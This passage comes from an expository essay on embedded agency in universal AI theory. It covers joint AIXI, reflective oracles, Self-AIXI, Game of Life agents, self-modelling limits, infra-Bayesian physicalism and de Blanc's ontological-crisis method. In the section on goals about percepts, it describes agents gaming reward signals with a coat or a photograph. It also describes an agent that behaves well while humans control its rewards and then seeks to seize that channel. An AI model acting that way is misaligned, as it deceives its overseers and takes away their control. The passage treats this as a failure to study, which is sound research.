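The change makes an agent's actions evidence about its world. Suppose two hypotheses about the corridor robot have equal weight. Under one, the robot moves right nine times in ten and the corridor has five cells, while under the other, it moves right one time in ten and the corridor has four. If the robot now moves right, joint AIXI's odds become nine to one in favor of five cells, before any report has arrived. AIXI's odds would stay even because its hypotheses don't predict actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe how joint AIXI chooses as a kind of evidential decision theory,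 under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about its situation.

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on an environment that copies each action back. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the same number. AIXI learns this easily because "copy the action" is one of its hypotheses and is never wrong, so the probability ξ gives to the true percepts stays above some fixed positive number, however long the history. Joint AIXI has no such hypothesis, because each of its programs must also produce the actions. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the true percepts falls towards zero, and its predictions of the next copy never converge to certainty. No computer could generate this sequence, because one of joint AIXI's hypotheses would then output the whole history correctly.

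Wyeth and Hutter also found a version that succeeds. Some programs stop producing output, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Once these are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns any deterministic environment whose percepts never run out, whatever actions it takes. This includes the copying environment. The original version therefore fails because it keeps giving too much probability to there being no next bit, not because it expects wrong copies. They doubt that the success extends to environments that involve chance, such as a corridor where the wheels sometimes slip, but leave the question open.

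The negative result is also limited because Wyeth and Hutter treated joint AIXI's actions as if an adversary had chosen them. They did so because its choices, like AIXI's, are too hard to compute to be among its own hypotheses. A working agent would choose its own actions and might never produce the harmful sequence. In the copying environment, for example, the best plan is to choose 1 every time, and that sequence is trivial to compute. So we don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments. The result shows only that an agent predicting its own actions can lose a guarantee that a boxed agent has.

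### Reflective oracles

An agent's predictions are sure to converge if what happens is among its hypotheses. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet when the world contains the agent, or other agents like it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why with two players who each have a list of strategies the other might use. Suppose the first player's best strategy isn't on the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's expectations, and so may change the second player's best strategy to one that isn't on the first player's list. Adding that one may change the first player's best strategy, and so on. The lists therefore have to contain, from the start, the best strategies for anyone who uses them.

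Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the main tool for this, the reflective oracle, in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer could answer in general, such as whether a given program will ever halt. An ordinary oracle wouldn't help AIXI much. It answers questions only about machines that don't use it, so an agent with the oracle would still be more powerful than the environments it considered. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. Each query specifies a machine and a number p, and the oracle answers whether the machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than p.

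A reflective oracle can avoid the paradox that self-reference seems to invite, because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than a half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is permitted.

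Reflective AIXI considers every environment that a machine with a reflective oracle could run. Such a machine can also run reflective AIXI, so the agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain reflective AIXIs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used this class of environments and showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can compute better and better approximations to the oracle's answers but can't determine how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and completed that solution. It proved that players with such hypotheses who repeat a known game forever come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone.

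Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Meulemans and colleagues are less satisfied, because reflective AIXI can model a world full of agents like itself but still treats its own policy as separate from that world. Its oracle is also partly arbitrary. When a machine might never halt, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either output, however simple or complex the machine is.

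### Self-AIXI

Other theorists gave the agent a model of itself. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It looks one step ahead instead of searching through every possible future. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its model of itself predicts.

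Looking one step ahead can amount to much longer planning. Once the self-model has learned that the agent always does this, its predictions of later actions include that step, so looking one step beyond them is like looking two steps ahead. The self-model can learn that too, and the effective horizon keeps growing. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under certain assumptions.

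One assumption is that the agent's true policy is among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues didn't show how to ensure this, but Wyeth and colleagues later showed how to do it with reflective oracles. Another is roughly that trying a new action wouldn't leave the agent in a position where its predicted behaviour falls much further short of the best possible. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this would hold for all but exotic sets of hypotheses. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, indicated that Self-AIXI can fail to converge to AIXI, and Meulemans and colleagues proved it for weights of Solomonoff's kind. They showed that Self-AIXI may never arrive at the best policy in some computable environment, even though the true environment is among its hypotheses, if the universal machine, which determines how long each program is, is badly chosen. Their proof draws on earlier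 work about dogmatic beliefs, where an agent may give so much weight to the possibility that an unfamiliar action will be disastrous that it never tries the action and never finds out that it is harmless.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a remedy in which the agent explores by choosing a random action with a small probability τ. This version provably becomes nearly optimal without the doubtful assumptions, but it never stops making random moves. If τ is 0.1 and the corridor robot has two commands, it will give the wrong one 5% of the time even when it knows the corridor perfectly.

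Self-AIXI remains a boxed agent in one important respect, because percepts change only its hypotheses about the environment and actions change only its hypotheses about itself. It can therefore learn about itself, but it cannot learn that parts of its environment are similar to it.

### Hypotheses that contain the agent

The framework that Meulemans and colleagues proposed in November 2025 joins the two sets of hypotheses. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, produces both the agent's actions and its percepts, as in joint AIXI, so an action or a percept can change the probability of the whole universe. Their framework also lets the agent be in its own hypotheses, which is new. They achieve this in two ways, one with reflective oracles and one with what they call a reflective universal inductor, a weighted mixture of programs that can consult the mixture's predictions. A program in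 the mixture can therefore include an agent that uses the mixture to predict its world. They prove that such a mixture exists, and that its predictions converge to the truth in any universe that one of its programs computes.

The two constructions have different drawbacks. The inductor avoids the arbitrary element in reflective oracles because it gives no weight to programs that never produce the next bit. But all the agents that use it must start from the same weights, and they can consult it only a limited number of times per action. They therefore can't plan exactly over an infinite future, and have to approximate this by looking further ahead as time goes on.

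An agent whose hypotheses include itself can use what it knows about itself to predict others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are copies of one program, a boxed agent still treats the other player's choice as fixed and defects. An agent that includes itself in its hypotheses can recognise that the other player will choose as it does, and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that Solomonoff-style weights always connect an agent's policy with its environment to some extent, because a universe takes fewer bits to describe when its parts share code.

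Meulemans and colleagues regard this evidential reasoning as the natural choice for an agent inside its world, whose decisions are not interventions from outside. But it can make dogmatic beliefs worse, because an agent may come to treat any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. They show that for any deterministic policy and environment, some initial beliefs would make that policy the agent's best response, however poor it really is.

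*From AGI to ASI* presents this framework as addressing both of AIXI's problems, which are that its hypotheses leave out AIXI itself and other agents like it. That is fair for what the agent can predict, but the framework relies on strong assumptions. No computer could run the agents or the universes they consider. All the agents must share one oracle, whose consistent answers exist before any of them acts. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to violate the grain of truth, and they leave open how an agent could safely change its own algorithm or goals. Each universe still produces actions and percepts in strict alternation, whereas Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent as having no such well-defined input and output channels.

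The framework seems to represent the Heating Up game better than AIXI does. A single program could run the agent's reasoning, count the steps, and destroy the prizes if the count gets too high. An environment that received only the finished action couldn't do this. But the agent still chooses only between P and X, so it could learn that it overheats without being able to decide to compute less.

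## Can an agent model a world that contains and computes it?

An agent can decide to compute less only if its computing is an event in its world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moved the agent's reasoning inside the environment in two steps.

### From shared memory to shared physics

In the first step, which they call space embedding, the agent's program and memory are in the environment, which can read and alter them. A separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the program. On each turn the program proposes its own next version, and the environment determines which version actually runs. For example, the corridor robot's program might propose an unchanged copy of itself, but a spark could flip a bit in the code so that "move left" adds one to the register from then on.

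This makes fixed input and output channels unnecessary, because percepts and actions can pass through the shared memory. The agent can also predict changes to itself, such as an engineer updating its code for a new sensor, which AIXI can't do even in principle. But no agent can match every other agent in every environment, because for any program there is an environment that always gives that program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1.

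In the second step, space-time embedding, the environment also runs the program. The theory then needs no separate limit on thinking time, because an agent gets only as much computation as its world provides. The agent's actions can also change the hardware it runs on. In the Heating Up game, for instance, an agent could try to slow down its own processor.

The best agent, π*, is then the starting program π₁ with the highest value V(π₁), among all programs of at most l bits, where

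V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ.

π₁ is the string of bits that the designers put in the agent's part of the memory, and πₜ is what the memory holds at step t. ρ is the probability that the environment will produce πₜ after the earlier contents. The utility u is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the history so far is. γₜ is the weight of step t, and the weights add up to 1. The V inside the brackets is the value of everything that happens later. The limit l applies only to the starting program, which may grow later.

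The equation has no symbols for actions or percepts. It selects a pattern of bits once, before anything happens, whereas AIXI's equation selects an action on every turn. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau describes the problem as finding the best initial setting for a block of memory somewhere in a realistic world.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of square cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Some patterns stay the same, such as a two-by-two block with no other live cells nearby, and others move, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that shifts one cell diagonally every four steps.

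The agent is a square of cells whose starting states the designers choose. Some pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 once it isn't. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart. Suppose the utility at successive steps is weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A starting state whose heart is certain to survive three steps and then be destroyed has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875. One whose heart has a 90% chance of surviving forever and a 10% chance of being destroyed at once has a value of 0.9, so it is the better agent.

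At the start, the agent is exactly the cells in the square. Orseau and Ring note that once it interacts with its surroundings, the boundary between them "may quickly blur or disappear". The heart may drift from its original cells, and parts of the agent may mix with debris from a collision. They suggest that after the start we can regard πₜ as a window onto whatever part of the grid the utility depends on. If the designers wanted as many live cells as possible, that window could be the whole grid. This makes it harder to ask whether an agent's ontology fits its world, because someone first has to say which cells are the agent.

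Some people objected that the framework loses the essential part of agency, dealing with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied in the interview that the framework, like the real world, also allows for stones, which ignore their inputs and always give the same output. The reply is fair, but it means that a high value is not evidence of a model. On an otherwise empty grid, a two-by-two block that is its own heart represents nothing but still gets the highest possible value.

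The framework also leaves self-reference to the agent. Orseau and Ring calculate the value of each starting program and pick the best, which may or may not reason about itself. Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence from the standpoint of a superintelligent designer who reasons about the world from outside, then places an agent in it. An agent inside the world can't take that standpoint. The equation is therefore a standard for judging embedded agents, but it doesn't explain how one could represent its world.

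### A patch with an exact edge

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the embedded agent a boundary by defining it as a finite region of its environment, with internal, input and output cells. The environment is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation, and local, meaning that one rule applies everywhere and each position's next state depends on only finitely many others. The paper's example is the Game of Life.

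If the agent's interior is a patch of 10 by 10 cells, it has 2^100 possible states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Although the grid is infinite, the patch's next state depends only on its own cells and the ring of 44 cells around it (12 × 12 − 10 × 10).

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the cells that can affect an agent's interior over some number of steps are exactly its input cells, the boxed description is correct, and the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a world it partially observes. Theorists can therefore derive the boxed description from a model of the world that doesn't assume it.

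The condition is easy to meet if the whole ring counts as input, but then every patch meets it, including an empty one. It is much harder to meet with the inputs designers have in mind. The corridor robot's sensor gives three reports, but heat or a falling block can also change the robot's register, so the sensor isn't its whole boundary. Slow agents are also open to interference from farther away. If a 10 × 10 patch needs ten steps to process a percept, any of the 30 × 30 − 10 × 10 = 800 cells within ten cells of it may interfere in the meantime.

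A pattern may also move out of the region, which is fixed. A glider, for example, leaves any patch of this size within about 40 steps. Someone who thinks of the agent as the moving pattern therefore can't identify it with a fixed set of cells.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that such an agent's finite number of states limits its memory, so there are patterns of behaviour it can't produce, however large it is. They also conclude that an agent made of many cells can't, in general, read or write single cells, and that its world may go through several steps for each of its own. An agent in Life might therefore represent gliders and walls but never detect a single live cell, so its model could lack the parts that both it and its world are made of.

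Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that an agent smaller than its world should never stop learning. They propose that such an agent should seek high interactivity, meaning that its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In practice, they measure interactivity by comparing the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. Deep networks with nonlinear layers failed to sustain interactivity, while deep networks with only linear layers succeeded, and larger linear networks did better.

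An agent with this goal has to keep learning, but largely because of how the goal is measured. A predictor that stops learning is the same as its frozen copy, so it scores 0. Other goals don't necessarily require an agent to keep learning. A robot delivering parcels in a corridor of four cells needs to know which cell it is in, however large the rest of the universe is.

### Can an agent fit inside its own head?

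Demski and Garrabrant make a stronger claim about size, writing that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." Because the agent is part of its environment, a complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would leave no room in the agent for anything else.

Counting the states supports this. The patch and its ring have 2^144 joint states, but the patch alone has only 2^100. For the patch to represent all the joint states, each of its states has to cover an average of 2^44 of them, or about 18 trillion. Making the agent bigger doesn't help. Suppose the corridor robot's register has to record both the robot's cell and the register's own contents. A register of n bits can be in 2^n states, and the robot can be in four cells, so there are 4 × 2^n = 2^(n + 2) combinations to record. That takes n + 2 bits, two more than the register has, whatever its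 size.

This argument covers all possible states, but some of them may never occur. If the two-bit register were never wrong, only four of the 16 combinations would arise. The value 11 could then mean "the robot is in the right-hand cell and the register holds 11", which would be a complete and correct record. The combinations the register can't record are the ones in which it is wrong. After the wheels slipped, the robot was in the third cell with its register at 11. The register can't record that combination because it would have to hold 11 to do so, and 11 already means that the robot is in the right-hand cell.

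One could also object that a model needn't have a separate state for everything it covers. A program can contain a description of itself that is shorter than the program. Consider this instruction:

*Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows the instruction prints all of it, although the quoted part is only about half the text. Quines, which are programs that print their own code, use the same trick.

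Stephen Kleene proved a general result of this kind, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. If f is any computable way of turning one program into another, then some program e computes the same thing as f(e). Let f turn each program x into a program that prints x. Then e prints its own code, so it is a quine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine in the same way, by letting f(x) be the procedure that builds a machine from the description x. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) observes that Kleene's proof in effect constructed a self-reproducing program before anyone had built a computer. The theorem also applies to agents: if f(x) is a program that plans deliveries using x as its description of itself, then some delivery program has a correct description of its own code.

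An agent might fit its whole world into its memory by storing a short description of it. The rule of Life takes two sentences to state. If the grid began as a pattern with a short recipe, an agent on it could store both the rule and the recipe. Everything that ever happens on the grid, including the agent's own thoughts, would follow from them. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

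Some worlds have no short description. There are fewer than 2^90 descriptions shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the patch's 2^100 states can have one. A compressed self-model is therefore possible in an orderly world but not guaranteed in general. The counting argument shows that an agent can't have a different state for each possible state of a world that includes it. Kleene's theorem shows that the agent's model can still include its own program. The two results are compatible because a model can describe how the world began and how it changes without recording its present state.

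### Working out what the description implies

The agent has to compute the present from the description, and that computation is part of what it is computing. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) concludes that nobody can simulate a universe from within, even with a quantum computer. Part of the argument is that an accurate simulation would contain an intelligent species that also wanted to simulate a universe and used its own computer to do it, which would lead to a hierarchy of simulations.

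That is too strong for an infinite grid. A Life pattern could store the grid's starting position, including itself, and compute the grid's history from there. Its simulation would eventually reach the moment when the simulated pattern began its own simulation, but by then the real grid would be far ahead. At any time, only finitely many nested simulations would have started. The simulation would never catch up with the real grid, and the pattern would need more and more cells for its memory.

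An agent can't use such a simulation to predict everything in time. Suppose the corridor robot's program predicts its next command and then gives the other one. Even if it has a perfect description of itself, no prediction it makes will be right, because the prediction is one of the causes of the command. MIRI gives a similar example in which the builders of an unfinished road look at a map of it and then build the road differently to prove the map wrong.

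An agent that can't work out all the consequences of its beliefs has what Demski and Garrabrant call logical uncertainty. This is a serious problem for Bayesian learning, where a hypothesis gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted a percept. If the agent doesn't know what the hypothesis predicted, it can't tell how much to change that probability. Simply updating on each new mathematical fact it proves can leave its beliefs swinging back and forth forever. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes an alternative. It weakens the usual requirement that no series of bets can guarantee the agent a loss, so that the requirement covers only betting strategies that can be computed quickly.

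An agent that knows what it will choose can also have trouble evaluating the alternatives. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows it will take the ten. It might use a conditional probability to work out what would happen if it took the five, but that requires dividing by the probability of taking the five, which is zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that instead looks for proofs about what each choice leads to. It takes the five if it can prove that the five is better, and otherwise takes the ten. Given enough time, it always takes the five. If it takes the five, then "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" counts as true in logic, because the first half is false. Löb's theorem turns this apparently circular reasoning into a valid proof. An agent that represents its own choice as one more fact about the world therefore needs another way to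 consider the choices it won't make.

### Linking physics to percepts

Even an agent with a perfect description of the physics has to connect it to what it observes. A complete list of live cells doesn't include the report "right end", so the agent also needs a bridge rule, such as "I receive the report 'right end' when these cells are live". Demski and Garrabrant describe one possible structure for naturalized induction, the problem of learning a model of a world that includes oneself. The agent would have knowledge of itself from introspection, hypotheses about the universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. They doubt whether this is the right structure, and note that it is not how we imagine babies learning.

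*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* calls such rules "extremely awkward". If an engineer swaps the two wires of the robot's sensor, the laws of physics stay the same but the bridge rule has to change, and an agent that treats the rule as fixed will misread everything afterwards. Still, the paper argues that an agent probably can't do without these rules. Learning requires something that causes updates and something that gets updated. An agent with percepts but no hypotheses would have no expectations, and one with hypotheses but no percepts would never learn. An agent with both but no link between them would collect data without using them. Percepts and hypotheses play different roles, but they needn't be different kinds of substance, since a percept may be a state of the same cells that the physics describes.

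A boxed learner avoids bridge rules by describing everything in terms of its percepts, but this distorts which hypotheses count as simple. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of believing that a basic constant of physics will double if every pixel of the agent's camera shows the same colour. This is easy to state in terms of pixels, so a learner that favours short programs gives it too much credence. Suppose it takes 10 bits to add such an exception to a program that outputs percepts, but 1,000 bits to add it to the laws of physics, because it must pick out one camera in the universe. With Solomonoff's weights, the exception makes the percept program about a thousand times less probable and the physics program 2^1000 times less probable.

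### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory that tries to remove this privilege. It builds on their earlier work on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyse learning without assuming that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of them and doesn't treat any as likelier than another. It chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is least bad. For example, the corridor robot might believe only that its wheels slip between one and three times in ten, and plan as if they slip three times in ten. That belief can be true even if the robot has no correct theory of its wheels.

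The physicalist version starts from computations instead of actions and percepts. It considers lists that give a possible answer to every computation the agent cares about. One list might give 63 for 7 × 9, and another 42. A hypothesis combines beliefs about which list is right with beliefs about the physical universe. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if the physical facts are compatible with only one answer to it. If someone enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the display is compatible with 63 but not 42, so the universe is running that computation.

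The list also includes the agent's own program. For each series of percepts the robot might have received, a computation gives the program's next command. The universe is running the program on those percepts if a different command from the program would have changed the robot's movements. The agent finds itself in the world by finding where its program makes a difference, without needing a separate rule to identify which circuits it is. Its goals are also about which computations run.

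Under the original theory's bridge transform, an agent could never rule out that additional computations were running. An agent that wanted a certain painful experience not to occur, for example, couldn't rule out that the universe was computing it somewhere. Because the agent judges by the worst case, every world would look equally bad to it. Agents in this theory could therefore only have goals under which running more computations is never worse. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this restriction with a new transform, which starts from the possibilities that assume no more computation than the physical facts require.

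The test for running a computation is easy to pass. Sixty-three cups in seven rows of nine also count as computing 7 × 9, because the number of cups depends on the answer. That seems harmless, but people who worry about counting a rock as running too many computations will want to know what the test rules out. The test also relies on what would be true if 7 × 9 were 42. It is unclear what it means to suppose that a mathematical fact is different, though the theory can treat 42 as an answer that the agent hasn't ruled out.

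*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that the theory handles embedded agency by default, since the robot or computer that runs the agent is just another part of the universe. The theory removes the boundary between agent and world from the agent's hypotheses. But an agent that can't compute all the consequences of its physics also can't compute exactly which programs the physics runs. The theory describes agents and worlds in the same terms, but it doesn't remove the limits on what an agent can store and predict.

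### The boundary as an abstraction

Another approach keeps the boundary between an agent and its environment but treats it as part of a high-level description. A list of particles doesn't include tables, yet a model that includes them can be accurate. Demski and Garrabrant say that any agent smaller than its world needs such high-level models. The boundary may also be part of these models.

Distant parts of a system often affect each other only through a few summary facts. The direction the robot's wheels turn affects the corridor's walls and parcels, but whether a circuit in its controller is at 4.9 or 5.0 volts does not. Likewise, what the controller does depends on whether the sensor reports "right end", not on the position of each air molecule in between. If we leave out everything that makes no difference at a distance, we can describe the controller by its commands and the corridor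 by the sensor's reports. The boxed agent is a correct description of the robot at this level, although there is no box at the level of molecules.

Engineers work hard to keep such descriptions true, but they may not succeed. According to MIRI's interview with Orseau, the traditional framework is quite safe provided that the agent's skull and brain are unbreakable, don't age, and are immune to drugs, heat, acceleration and magnetic fields. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may start to compute differently than it assumes. An agent that treats its brain as outside the world can still predict that an anvil will crush its sensors and motors, but it can't represent a bump that only changes how it reasons. The Heating Up game involves the same kind of failure.

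On this view, the agent doesn't need a sharp boundary. The light from the green wall, the sensor's output and the signal in the wire behind it carry almost the same information, so it makes little difference which of them we call the percept. The choice matters when the candidates differ, as when the robot mistakes a green coat for the wall. If the percept is the fact that the end of the corridor is near, the robot is wrong about its own percept, whereas if it is the signal in the wire, the robot is right about the percept and wrong about the corridor.

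Some boundaries allow better predictions than others, so the choice of boundary isn't arbitrary. Three reports and two commands are enough to describe what normally passes between the controller and the corridor. A line through the middle of the controller's processor would cut across thousands of wires, and a short summary of one half wouldn't be enough to predict the other. In Life, every patch has an exact boundary, but only some patterns can be predicted nearly as well from a much shorter summary of the surrounding cells as from the cells themselves.

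An artificial agent may also be able to copy itself and divide itself among many computers and robots, and Orseau asks how we could then identify it as a single agent. If the parts constantly exchange their whole memories, no short summary separates them, and it makes sense to treat them as one agent. Each part has its own boundary if they exchange only an occasional message, and the other parts then belong to the world it has to model.

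## What happens to an agent's goals when its ontology changes?

An agent that learns about its world will sometimes replace its model with a better one, but its makers may have stated its goal in terms of the old one. De Blanc calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis, using "ontology" in the agent theorist's sense. He assumes that the goal is a utility function, which gives each state in the agent's model a number, higher for better states. If the new model has different states, the function has no values for them, and the agent can't plan until it has them.

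He first illustrates it with an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. The new model may not include atoms at all. The room is as warm as before, but the agent can't tell that from the new model.

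### Goals about percepts

The makers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of percepts, because the possible sequences of percepts stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe. AIXI, for example, maximises the numbers in its reward channel. If the corridor robot's goal were to receive the report "right end" as often as possible, the goal would be the same whether the corridor had four cells or five.

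De Blanc rejects this solution. People build agents to change the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may learn to manipulate. The robot could get its favourite report by hanging a green coat in front of its sensor. Soares gives the example of an agent rewarded when smiling faces appear on its video input. If it is clever enough, it will put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there. He doesn't think having people hand out the rewards would help, since the agent could behave well while they controlled the reward channel and look for a way to take it from them.

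Unexpected solutions of this kind don't require much intelligence. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that oscillates. The search turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

Later work has generalized AIXI's goals without removing this difficulty. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with almost any continuous utility function over the agent's history, so the environment only needs to send observations. But the history still consists of the agent's actions and observations, so two worlds that produce the same history get the same utility, even if one contains a delivered parcel and the other a coat.

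### From four cells to five

De Blanc therefore tries to translate a goal about the world from one model to another. His robot believes its corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end, then discovers there are five. He thinks it should now stand at the new right end. One might also argue, though it is a stretch, for the cell just before the new end, which is as far from the left end as the old goal was.

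Both models are finite-state models, in which the robot's command and present state determine the probabilities of the next state, and the state determines the probabilities of each sensor report. In the four-cell model, each column in this table gives the probabilities for one starting cell:

| Four-cell model | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Move right" leads to cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
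| to cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Report is "left end" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "neither" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows are the matrix T₀ᴿ, and the last three are the matrix A₀. A third matrix, T₀ᴸ, is the mirror image of T₀ᴿ and covers "move left". The five-cell model has the corresponding matrices T₁ᴿ, T₁ᴸ and A₁:

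| Five-cell model | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Move right" leads to cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Report is "left end" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "neither" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

De Blanc looks for a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a second map from old states to new ones. He writes the second as φ⁻¹, but it need not be a true inverse, so ψ is a less misleading name. The maps should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' labels. If the models are nearly the same, the maps should come close to pairing each state with its counterpart.

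A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of a command in the new model, we can translate the present state into the old model with φ, apply the command there, and translate the result back with ψ. This detour should give nearly the same answer as the new model does directly. The old model's reports, reached through φ, should also match the new model's reports. De Blanc applies the same tests in the other direction and minimises the total error:

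Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where x is each command in turn. (The two terms for reports follow his description in words, because the matrices in his printed formula have incompatible sizes.) D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns. In these corridors every outcome is certain, so each column's error is simply log(1/q), where q is the probability that the detour gives to the correct outcome. The error is zero if q is 1 and infinite if q is 0.

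De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small changes that reduced the total until none did. This is called hill-climbing, and it can stop at a solution that is only better than its neighbours. The best φ from ten runs was:

| Old cell | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
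| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match, and the new middle cell is divided almost equally between the two old middle cells. The best ψ was:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the robot moves right from the third of the five cells to the fourth. On the detour, φ puts it in the old second or third cell with about equal probability, and the command moves it to the old third or fourth. ψ then gives the new fourth cell a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, so the error is log(1/0.36), or about 1.02. The old model's four states can't distinguish all five cells, so a robot that starts in the middle cell comes back to it only 28% of the time when its state is translated into the old model and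 back. De Blanc remarks that this round trip nearly recovers the original state, which is true at the ends of the corridor.

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. The robot calculates the utility of each new cell by averaging the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in that cell's column of φ. The result is 0 for the first four cells and 1 for the fifth, so the robot should go to the new right end. The sensor reports rule out stopping one cell short. If φ matched the new fourth cell with the old fourth cell, it would predict "right end" where the sensor reports "neither", and the error would be infinite.

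A reader in the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why de Blanc chose this measure of error, which changes when the two distributions swap places. He doesn't explain, but one reason to use it is that the infinite penalty rules out any map that treats as impossible something the model predicts. Another reader thought it premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical problems about ontologies were unsolved. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models with the same commands and reports, and it takes too much computation for large models.

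### Staircases

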